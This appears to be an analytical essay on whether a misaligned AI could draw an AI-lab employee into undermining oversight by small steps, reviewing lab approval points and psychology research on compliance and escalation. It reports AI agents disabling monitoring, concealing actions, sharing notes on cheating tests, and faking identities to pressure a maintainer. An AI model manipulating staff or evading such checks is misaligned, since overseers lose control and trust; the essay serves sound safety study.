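# Gradual entrapment of insiders: how an AI system might draw a laboratory employee into undermining oversight

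## What is gradual entrapment of an insider, and why would an AI system need one?

Gradual entrapment means drawing a person into serious wrongdoing by small steps, each of which makes it harder to refuse the next or report the last. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or decisions. In espionage stories, a handler (the person who recruits and directs an insider for an outside party) asks for something harmless long before asking for something secret. A newer worry is that an AI system could act as the handler, with an employee of the company that built it as the insider.

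The worry arises only if the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. No developer can yet rule that out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who conceded in September 2026 that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough. A misaligned system would sooner or later run into oversight, the checks people use to watch, test, restrict, correct or shut down an AI system. It might get past some of those checks by technical means, but others end in a decision by an employee.

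### Models at work inside the company that built them

AI developers rely heavily on their own models as agents, programs that take a task and then write code, use tools and launch experiments for hours with little further instruction. As of August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

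Laboratory staff often use a model before anyone else does, and sometimes it is never released. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving it to a small group of customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company had a stronger system that it did not plan to release. Other AI models do most of the monitoring. At Anthropic, these monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

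### Acts that still need an employee

A misaligned AI system might want a person's help because some permissions are held only by people. For example, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, and a second employee had to approve any request for access to model weights. Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

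Changes to code are another. People at Anthropic review code before it enters the shared codebases, which hold most of the nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure but only some of the research code. People also sign off on tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced as a step before deploying agents built on a new model more widely inside the company. The value of such a review depends on the judgement of whoever accepts its result.

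Exceptions to rules are less visible. Companies use classifiers, small models that block risky actions by agents, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that users can choose which categories to block and which exceptions to allow. Senior people and committees still make the large decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents. But much more junior staff handle access requests, code reviews and exceptions as part of their ordinary work, so the pool of relevant employees extends beyond executives.

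An AI system may not need any of these people. OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic acknowledges that simple ways to disable its monitoring exist. An agent that can switch off a monitor on its own gains little from slowly entrapping an engineer, who could report it at any time. In its April update, Anthropic analysed six routes to serious harm, involving research, code, training data, the model's weights and unmonitored copies of the model. Manipulating an employee is not one of them, although the company's general description of the threat does include tampering with an organisation's decision-making. Anthropic argues that the six routes, and others like them, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

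But an employee can provide a legitimate record, which a break-in cannot, so the approved change looks like every other approved change. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) treats employees as a weak point in the security system because they make the final decisions. Anthropic does not claim that its protections for model weights stop "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

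An AI system may not need an insider for long, either. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect agents to be building their successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. As agents take over approvals, fewer people will be worth entrapping, though for a while each one who remains will matter more.

### What the term covers

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists Jeffrey Rubin and Joel Brockner used "entrapment" to describe how people put more and more into a failing course of action to justify or recover what they had already put in. Their participants could trap themselves without anyone encouraging them, whereas gradual entrapment of an insider adds a second party who benefits from each step.

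A single bribe or threat presents the whole demand at once, so the person can refuse before doing anything wrong. In gradual entrapment, the pressure comes largely from what the person has already done. It may still end with a threat, but one that uses the employee's earlier actions against them.

An honest error can look much like entrapment from outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traces it to a "misunderstanding" between the two organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an episode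 that looks even more like an exception to a rule, because work continued with a safeguard off. Anthropic reviewed the chats, found no clearly concerning misuse and published the lapse. It also concluded that similar problems it did not yet know about were now more likely. An investigator can therefore infer very little about motive from a missing safeguard. Error and entrapment differ in the sequence of requests that led to the lapse, and in whether somebody had a reason to hide it.

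Gradual entrapment differs from the legal defence of entrapment, which in American criminal law protects defendants whom government agents induced to commit crimes they were not otherwise disposed to commit. Gradual entrapment involves no police, and the term does not imply that the employee is guilty or innocent.

Several writers also use "insider" for the AI system itself. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. In gradual entrapment, the insider is a human and the AI system acts as the handler, though the AI system could also be an insider in this broader sense.

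Martin and Mercer compare human insiders on scales that include intentionality, the extent to which a person knowingly does something illicit, and external influence, the extent to which somebody else manipulates, directs or coerces the person. An entrapped employee is under external influence from the start and moves along the scale of intentionality, at first doing illicit things unknowingly and later doing them knowingly.

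### Three end states

An insider can do harm without bad intent. The American definitions that Pistillo, Stix and colleagues collect include people who act unwittingly and people who believe they are in the right. An employee who has come to serve a misaligned system's ends could fit either description, or could intend harm.

The *unwitting helper* does not know that anything is wrong. For example, an engineer might approve a change after reading a summary in which the system left out that the change also reduces what the logs record. Influencing someone in this way does not require a long campaign. In one trial that the *Handoff* report cites, people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The unwitting helper has nothing to hide, and would probably raise the alarm on learning the truth.

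The *sincere advocate* acts knowingly and believes the action is right. For example, a researcher becomes convinced after months of good results that a particular monitor wastes effort, and argues in meetings for its removal. Colleagues can hear the argument and answer it. But the researcher may be right. People at AI developers often disagree about safeguards for good reasons, and a company that treated every such argument as a warning sign would lose the benefit of hearing them.

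The *compromised employee* knows that something is wrong and keeps quiet out of fear. For example, an employee breaks the rules by letting an agent use their personal credential to meet a deadline, and does it again the following week. The employee later learns that the agent altered a safety test during the second session. Reporting the alteration would mean admitting to lending the credential twice, so the employee says nothing, and would have to explain that silence too if they reported it later.

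Only the compromised employee is entrapped in the full sense. The other two conditions matter because they may come first. A person can begin as an unwitting helper, discover what happened, and then decide whether to report it.

### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that an AI system might weaken oversight in this way rests on five premises, and a person can accept some and reject others.

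1. *A system would try.* It would need a goal that oversight obstructs, and it would have to turn to people when technical routes were also open. The misbehaviour that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview was mostly of another sort: the model sometimes ignored instructions to get round an obstacle in its assigned work, and it concealed such actions, or was dishonest about them, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of completions. Anthropic found no evidence of a hidden goal behind this.

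2. *It can influence people enough.* The people in question are skilled, they know that the system might be misaligned, and they have colleagues to consult. Dassanayake and colleagues thought the models of 2025 probably incapable of a sustained campaign of manipulation in the real world, a judgement about systems that much stronger ones have since replaced.

3. *Small steps work on people.* Psychologists speak of a foot-in-the-door effect, a higher rate of agreement to a large request among people who were first asked a small one. For entrapment the effect has to survive when the large request is a serious breach and the person stands to lose a career.

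4. *The employee finds it hard to get out.* This depends heavily on the cost of disclosure, meaning what an employee expects to lose by reporting his or her own part in a breach. An employer can change that cost, which makes this premise unlike the others.

5. *Nobody notices in time.* A trust trap would help here: trust reduces checking, less checking finds fewer breaches, and the lack of findings raises trust. Slow detection certainly happens. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that a group of models had set up an internal message board to swap notes on cheating in tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Google DeepMind has argued that its models could not scheme (pursue hidden goals) well enough to do severe harm, and the argument assumes that oversight of internal AI systems is at least as strong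 as oversight of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated".

All five conditions must hold for an employee to be compromised. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a sequence of events can be improbable even when each step is plausible. An employee who helps unwittingly doesn't have to be drawn in by small steps or be afraid of owning up, so a system that wanted an approval might well get it more easily by misdescribing what the approval was for.

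Thousands of agents talk to staff every day, so even an approach that rarely works could succeed once, which may be all the system needs. But every failed approach leaves behind a person who can report it. Anthropic makes a related point about covert attacks through code. Suppose a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, and does so at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack. It will still make either no attacks or at least two about 63 per cent of the time, and repeated attempts give monitors more to find. Repeated approaches to employees would carry the same risk for the system, and employees also talk to each other.

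### Is there a real case?

There is no known public record of an AI system drawing an AI developer's employee into wrongdoing by small steps. One web search and one news search in December 2026 found none. Even a more thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no case exists, because an unwitting helper wouldn't know there was anything to report, a compromised employee would have strong reasons to stay silent, and developers choose what to disclose. Still, developers disclosed several embarrassing incidents in 2026, which makes it somewhat less likely that they are concealing a known case.

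The closest recorded case involved an open-source maintainer who was a stranger to the AI system, rather than an insider. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber exercise 122 times with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious sequence, the agent wrote malicious code for a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

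Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the assigned task, and cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed the situation was a fictional test. In its reply, Anthropic stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions" and the absence of specific limits on how the agent could use the internet (Liu and Gold, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, CNN).

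The incident gives the first premise some support, since an agent that needed a human's approval tried to influence that human. It has little bearing on the third and fourth premises, because the maintainer owed the agent nothing, had made no earlier concession to it and could safely refuse. An employee several steps into an entrapment would no longer be in that position.

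## Do small steps lead people to larger ones?

Gradual entrapment depends on small steps leading people to larger ones. Psychologists have tested this for sixty years, mostly with innocuous requests. The few who tested it with cheating and bribery got conflicting results.

### Requests for a favour

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser ran the founding experiments and published them in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a caller phoned women in Palo Alto, California, with eight questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later the same caller asked each woman to let five or six men into her house for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify every household product. Of the 36 women in this group, 52.8 per cent agreed. In another group of 36, who heard only the large request, 22.2 per cent agreed.

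Two more groups of 36 women help to explain the gap. In one, the caller asked each woman whether she would answer the soap questions but never asked them, and 33.3 per cent of the group later agreed to the visit. In the other, the caller just introduced himself and described his organisation, and 27.8 per cent agreed. Having spoken to the caller before made little difference, and promising to help made only slightly more. Most of the increase appeared only when women had done the small favour.

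About a third of the women refused the first request, to discuss soap, and none of them later accepted the visit. Freedman and Fraser rightly kept these women in the totals. If they had counted only the women who agreed to the first request, the rate of agreement to the second would have been close to 80 per cent, but much of that would have come from selecting women who were agreeable to begin with. Anyone who studies only people who took the final step, as readers of spy cases do, faces the same problem.

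In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Of 24 householders who had received no earlier request, 16.7 per cent agreed. Of 25 who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76 per cent agreed. Among householders first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47.4 per cent agreed, even though the petition involved a different task and a different subject. This time a different person made the second request, without knowing who had granted the first. That removed a weakness of the telephone study, in which the caller knew each woman's group and could have unintentionally pressed some of them harder.

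Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a request begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. The petition result fits this, since signing a petition about scenery does not commit anyone to displaying a road-safety sign. If this explanation is right, the early favours used to entrap an employee would not have to resemble the later breach.

Estimates of the effect have shrunk a great deal since 1966, when Freedman and Fraser's soap questions led 31 more people in 100 to agree to the large request. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) pooled the early experiments and found that nearly half showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) put the average correlation between receiving a small first request and granting the large one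 at about 0.11. If 45 of 100 people would agree to something when asked directly, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 11 more would agree after a small request. For a request as unpopular as the lawn sign, which about 17 in 100 accepted when asked directly, it means about nine more.

Jerry Burger's 1999 review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, explains some of the variation. Burger found the effect stronger when people carry out the small request instead of only agreeing to it, when someone tells them they are helpful, and when the large request continues the small one. But the effect can vanish or reverse if people learn that few others granted the first request. This can also happen if the same person immediately makes a larger request, apparently because people notice the attempt to influence them.

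Even the original procedure no longer works reliably. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a close replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request raised agreement to the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. These results do not prove that the effect is zero, because a small effect is hard to detect. An experimenter needs roughly 320 people in each group, about nine times as many as Freedman and Fraser had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 56 per cent. Most likely, a small effect exists but depends on circumstances, and the first experiments overstated it.

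The people in these studies risked at most a lost afternoon or an uglier lawn. An employee who disables a safeguard risks their career, and hardly anyone would agree to do that without a smaller request first. It isn't clear that the increase of 11 in 100 would hold for a request like that.

### Fifteen volts at a time

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he began at Yale University in 1961, did involve a serious act. Participants believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give another volunteer, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The machine's 30 switches went from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The learner was an actor and received no shocks.

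In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. According to an Open University course, five of the other 14 refused to continue after the learner's violent protest, four gave one more shock and stopped, and the remaining five broke off before the end of the scale.

In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert pointed to the small size of the steps. The first shock signals a mistake more than it punishes, so nobody has an obvious reason to refuse to give it. The second is barely stronger, so a person who gave the first has no new reason to object, and the same is true of each later shock. Grzyb and Doliński call this a "multiple foot-in-the-door" in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, but they concede that nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically. The account closely resembles what gradual entrapment would require.

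Milgram's design could not demonstrate that small steps lead people to larger ones, because every participant who followed instructions went through the same series of gradually increasing shocks. To measure the effect of the small steps, he would have needed a second group ordered to give a severe shock straight away. Without that comparison, their effect cannot be separated from the effects of an authority in the room, the strangeness of the situation and the speed of events.

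Some comparisons between Milgram's conditions suggest that increasing the shocks gradually was not enough by itself to keep most participants going. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) cites an analysis by Künstler, who sorted the conditions by whether a participant had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, 54.61 per cent of participants went to the end in conditions that required a confrontation, compared with 11.25 per cent in those that did not. On this account, people kept going largely because they dreaded being rude to the experimenter in person.

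In another condition, Milgram let participants choose the shock level themselves after each mistake. They could have raised it step by step, but almost nobody did, and only one of 40 reached 450 volts.

Dominic Packer (2008) reanalysed eight conditions in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* and found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. The step from 135 to 150 volts is no larger than any other, but it changed the meaning of continuing because the learner was no longer a volunteer. Small increments evidently do not prevent people from noticing a change in kind, at least when someone loudly draws attention to it.

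The experimenter's prompts are further evidence of this. He had four set prompts for participants who hesitated, and the first three were fairly polite. The fourth told participants they had no choice, and according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, it always led to outright refusal. That prompt also contradicted an earlier promise that anyone could withdraw, so participants may have been reacting more to the broken promise than to the order.

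Ethics boards no longer allow Milgram's full procedure. Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped everyone at 150 volts. He also screened out people likely to react badly and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their payment, according to *Obedience to Authority*, teaching material from FORRT, a network for reproducible research. Of 40 people in the basic condition, 28 were ready to go on after the learner's demand, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's comparable version. Burger chose this cut-off because 26 of those 33 had continued to the maximum. Treating his 28 as people who would have gone to 450 volts assumes that the old pattern still holds, which his experiment could not check.

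Polish researchers have used the same shortened series of ten switches. *New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) reports that 90 per cent of participants pressed the last one. In the 2025 experiment, 36 of 40 people in the ordinary role did so, which is the same rate. Among participants who first taught the learner the material themselves, 31 of 40 pressed all ten. The difference was not statistically significant, although the experimenter had to prompt these participants more often. Because every participant was given the same ten steps, these studies cannot show whether fewer people would have gone as far if asked to take a single large step.

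### Cheating that grows

Studies of dishonesty are more relevant to the question because the early steps are already slightly wrong. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the moral slippery slope effect as a tendency to repeat and escalate unethical behaviour once it has begun. Under that definition, people who cheat a little may go on to cheat more either because they were always inclined to or because the small act changed what they would do next. Entrapment requires the second, stronger claim.

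In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh and colleagues (2015) tested whether people cheat more when temptation grows gradually. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds for cash. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and could earn $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For the third group, the rate rose in stages from $0.25 to $2.50. All three groups had the same rate in the last round, and the students whose pay had risen gradually cheated most.

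The paper attributes the result to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of seeing an act as wrong. A student who has overstated a score for 25 cents already has a justification when a dollar is at stake. According to *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025), people seem to disengage less when the consequences of a selfish act are plain to them, or when something makes them cautious and intent on avoiding mistakes.

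This is the best evidence for a slope in actual wrongdoing, but the experiment was small, with 73 students in three groups of about 24. The groups also differed in more than the size of the steps. Students in the abrupt group had spent two rounds with no reason to cheat, which may have built a habit of honest reporting. The experiment therefore compares practice in petty dishonesty with practice in honesty, and it can't show how much the gradualness itself added. Nobody asked the students to cheat, so the experiment also doesn't show how people respond to such requests.

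Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, followed people's lies over many trials. Eighty participants advised a partner on how much money a glass jar of pennies contained. When the payment rules rewarded participants for misleading the partner, their lies grew from trial to trial.

The scans also showed that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded less and less to self-serving lies. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* notes that the size of the drop between two trials predicted how much the lie would grow on the next. Garrett and colleagues take this as a sign that people get used to lying, as they get used to a smell. But the scans cannot show that the weaker response caused the bigger lies, because both could result from a participant gradually realizing that nobody would object.

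Garrett's participants became more dishonest without being told to, which suggests that an employee's small irregularities could grow without a handler. The experiment shows that dishonesty can escalate, but no group was given the chance to tell a large lie at the outset, so it does not show that starting small produces more dishonesty than a sudden temptation would. Reeck also points to a "cheat-at-the-end effect", in which people save their cheating for the last opportunity. If participants know how many rounds remain, a rise in cheating towards the end may have nothing to do with the earlier steps.

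### Colleagues who watch it happen

A laboratory would also want to know whether a gradual decline in someone's honesty fools the people around them. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) appeared to answer this, but its finding can no longer be used as evidence. The paper reported that, in four laboratory studies, participants given the job of catching cheats objected less when another person's honesty declined gradually than when it collapsed at once. Writers on business ethics have often cited this finding, which closely fits the trust trap.

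Many Co-Authors is a project in which people who published with Francesca Gino state who collected and held the data for each study. In its *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Max Bazerman answered for all four studies in the 2009 paper that Gino was involved in collecting the data, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a register of replications, lists one attempt for the paper, which failed and may be the same replication.

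A Harvard Business School committee investigated Gino's research (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*). *The Fraudulent Science of Success* reports that the committee concluded she had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino denies it. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, and nobody has shown that its data are false. One of the four is a 2012 paper on honesty pledges that she wrote with Bazerman and three others. Its publisher has retracted it, and FORRT lists a failed replication of that one too.

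The 2009 finding failed a direct replication and one of its two authors has disowned it, so it should not count as evidence here, whatever happened with the data. Colleagues may well overlook a slow decline in conduct, but the evidence for that will have to come from elsewhere, such as the records of real insiders.

### A steep cliff

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) tested directly whether small bribes lead to larger ones. It used a game in which companies compete for a public contract and a player can bribe the official who awards it. Players were more likely to offer a severe bribe when they could do so at once than when they had to offer a minor one first, though the payoffs were the same on both routes.

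In all four experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that players were more likely to commit severe bribery when the chance came abruptly than when they had already engaged in minor corruption. This is striking because the players on the gradual route had already shown some willingness to bribe, so they should have been more likely to go further even if the route itself had no effect. The researchers also checked whether players judged the acts differently on the two routes, but this did not explain the gap.

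One explanation is that a single large offence is easier to excuse than a series. Someone who bribes once can call it an exception, but someone who has already bribed and is considering a bigger bribe has to accept a less flattering description of what they are doing. If so, self-justification could discourage larger offences as easily as it encourages them. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* also casts doubt on one of the standard demonstrations of self-justification.

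The participants were playing a short game, with no career at stake and no relationship with the official to maintain. A real bribe also takes time to arrange, which gives people a chance to back out that the players didn't have. But the maths problems that students cheated on were no more realistic. Of the experiments that compared gradual with abrupt wrongdoing and whose data nobody has disowned, these four test more directly whether a minor offence leads to a severe one. Their results give no basis for treating the slippery slope as a general law.

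### Why the results might differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| Experiment | The first step | What brings on the next step | Were small steps more effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Fraser | A harmless favour | Somebody asks | Yes, though later studies found much less |
| Milgram | A barely noticeable shock | An authority insists | No comparison with a single large step |
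| Welsh and colleagues | Slight cheating for small sums | The reward rises, and the student decides | Yes |
| Garrett and colleagues | A slight lie | The participant decides alone | Lies grew, but no comparison with an abrupt start |
| Köbis and colleagues | A minor bribe | A chance arises, and the player decides | No, they were less effective |

Seeing where the steps lead may help people resist, but it is not always enough. Players in a bribery game have some idea of what is coming because the contract and the official are there from the start, whereas the householders in California did not know that a request for a bigger sign would follow. If foresight does help, an employee whose early steps are innocent is very vulnerable because there is nothing yet to see, and an employer could help by describing the pattern to staff in advance. But Milgram's participants could see the full range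 of shocks from the start, including a printed warning of danger near the top, and most still went to the maximum with someone beside them telling them to continue. An employee who knows the pattern would probably also need an easy way to stop.

Another possibility is that a wrongful first step acts as a warning. Even a minor bribe is a bribe, so players have to decide what sort of people they are before the severe bribe comes up, which they don't have to do when answering questions about soap. If this is the explanation, the results of Köbis and colleagues offer no reassurance about an employee who starts with ordinary favours, because those favours would give no warning. The foot-in-the-door studies would then be the closest guide. Based on them, we would expect a small increase in willingness, with perhaps a dozen more people in a hundred agreeing to a mild request and an unknown number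 more agreeing to a grave one.

But innocent steps give the employee nothing to hide, which is a drawback for a handler. An employee who has only done harmless favours can refuse the next request, or tell a colleague about the whole series, without getting into trouble. The employee becomes reluctant to report only after doing something improper, and the bribery experiments suggest that people may pull back at that first improper act.

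Who drives the escalation may also matter. When Milgram's experimenter set the steps, 26 of 40 people reached the maximum shock, but only one did when participants set them. If so, an employee who deals with a persistent requester would be in more danger than one left alone with a temptation. Garrett's results complicate this, because his participants escalated without any pressure, but only when they themselves gained. An employee who gains from a shortcut, for instance by meeting a deadline, might take larger ones unprompted. To an observer, that would look the same as entrapment, even though no handler was involved.

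According to Burger's review, the foot-in-the-door effect tends to fail when the same person asks for more immediately. A handler who is always present therefore has to wait or have someone else make the second request. Each extra step also gives the target another chance to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 people would commit a serious breach if someone proposed it outright. A handler who starts with a minor breach might persuade 70 of them, and half of those might then commit the serious one. The people who took the first step are now more willing than before, at 50 per cent instead of 40, but only 35 commit the serious breach. Small steps can therefore make individuals more willing and still recruit fewer people than an outright proposal. They work better when almost nobody would accept the outright proposal, which is probably the situation at an AI developer, or when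 anyone who refused it would report it to security.

None of these researchers tested the kind of step the hypothesis relies on most, which looks innocent when the person takes it and turns out later to have been wrong. For example, an engineer approves a routine change, learns a week later that it switched off some of the logging, and then receives another request. By then, the engineer already has the first approval to explain. An experimenter could imitate this by telling participants halfway through that a task they had already finished had harmed someone, then letting them choose between reporting it and continuing. The foot-in-the-door results suggest that some would continue because they had started, while the bribery results suggest that many would stop once they saw what they were part of. But an engineer who quietly declines the next request without reporting the first change still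 leaves the logging off.

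## Why do people find it hard to stop or to own up?

Stopping and owning up are separate decisions, and either can be hard. An engineer who quietly declines the next request has stopped but has not owned up. Psychologists have mostly studied the difficulty of stopping, through research on escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Their best-known results have only partly held up. Owning up depends more on the consequences for the employee, who can have sound selfish reasons to stay silent without any bias.

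### The second investment

Research on escalation largely goes back to one experiment with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had them make financial decisions for an imaginary company with a consumer division and an industrial division. One division first received $10 million. Participants then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

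He had some participants choose the first division themselves, while others learned that another financial officer had chosen it. He also varied how the divisions then performed. For some participants the chosen division recovered and the other declined, and for others the chosen division declined further and the other improved.

Participants gave more money to the division chosen earlier when they had chosen it themselves, and also when it was doing badly. The two factors reinforced each other, so participants gave the most when they had chosen the division themselves and it had then done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, which means changing one's beliefs or later choices to make an earlier choice look right. By putting the money elsewhere, participants would be admitting that the first $10 million was a mistake, whereas investing in the same division again let them believe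 it might not have been.

The effects were modest even in the original data. Responsibility accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how much people allocated, after setting aside the other factors. The extra effect of combining responsibility with failure accounted for about 2 per cent.

People can also get stuck without making any new investment. In *Factors affecting entrapment in waiting situations*, Rubin and Brockner (1975) offered 72 undergraduates a large jackpot for solving crossword clues. The jackpot shrank as time passed. Some clues were so hard that participants needed a dictionary, but they had to wait in line for it and it never came.

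Participants tended to wait too long, especially when the jackpot shrank slowly, when they had no chart of their losses, and when they believed they were first in line instead of third. An engineer who means to restore a disabled log "after this release" is in a similar position. One more day without the log does little harm, nobody is counting the days, and the release always looks close.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the research that followed. It covered more than 160 studies, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018). It linked escalation to money and time already spent, responsibility for the first decision, experience, confidence, and the regret people expected to feel if they gave up. One of the strongest predictors was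 ego threat, the danger that failure poses to a person's reputation or self-image. If these findings carry over to AI developers, senior engineers might find it harder to back out than new recruits, since they have more experience, more confidence and more reputation to lose. But flaws in the original studies also affect a meta-analysis, and nearly all of these studies were done before psychologists began to register their analyses in advance.

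### What the replications found

Some studies, including one from early in the literature, have failed to reproduce Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which Staw had seen the most escalation and found none. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and the rest divided the money about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate the result with 365 Polish speakers and also found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects.

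FORRT's register entry for Staw lists that failure and one mixed result, from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. They tested whether handing a project to someone new reduces escalation, and in the first of their two experiments they found no evidence that the effect was stable over time.

The closest copy of Staw's procedure came almost fifty years after the original. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, registered their plan in advance and gave 400 Americans the same company, the same financial data and the same $20 million. On average, participants gave these amounts to the division that had received the first investment:

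| Who made the first choice | The division then did well | The division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Another financial officer | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

Responsibility had an effect close to the size that Staw reported. The effect of failure was also about as large as in 1976, but in the opposite direction, with people giving less to a division that was doing badly. Being responsible for a failure, the combination that had produced Staw's main result, had no detectable effect beyond the separate effects of responsibility and failure.

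People who had picked a failing division gave it $8.41 million, when an even split would have given each division $10 million. "Escalation" is a strong word for this, because they were pulling back, though less sharply than people who had inherited somebody else's choice.

The responsibility effect is doubtful evidence for self-justification, although Dhanda and colleagues count it as support. In their figures, people who had made the first choice gave a failing division $1.42 million more than people who had not, and gave a thriving division $2.47 million more. Someone whose choice is thriving has nothing to justify. A simpler reading is that people pick the division they like better and go on liking it.

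The same team also tested a related claim about regret. They asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon, which either they had placed or a friend had placed and then handed over to them. Neither responsibility for the bet nor the prospect of finding out what would have happened changed people's willingness to continue. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, however, found that anticipated regret did play a role in experiments with innovation managers. The effect of an earlier mistake on later escalation depended on whether the manager had kept a bad project or dropped a good one. Regret can evidently make people either more or less likely to continue, so it is a poor basis for predicting that an employee will carry on.

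The evidence still suggests that people tend to favour their own earlier choices, but the evidence that they cling to them harder *because* those choices are failing is now weak. Someone who learns that an earlier approval went wrong may be slow to reverse it, but psychologists have not shown that bad news will usually make her approve more of the same.

### Saving face or chasing losses?

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, offers a rival explanation to self-justification. It holds that people become willing to gamble when they face losses. Many would rather flip a coin between losing $200 and losing nothing than accept a certain loss of $100, even though the average loss is the same. Similarly, a manager who closes a failing project makes the loss certain, while spending more offers some chance of recovering it. The manager may therefore keep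 spending without feeling any need to justify past decisions.

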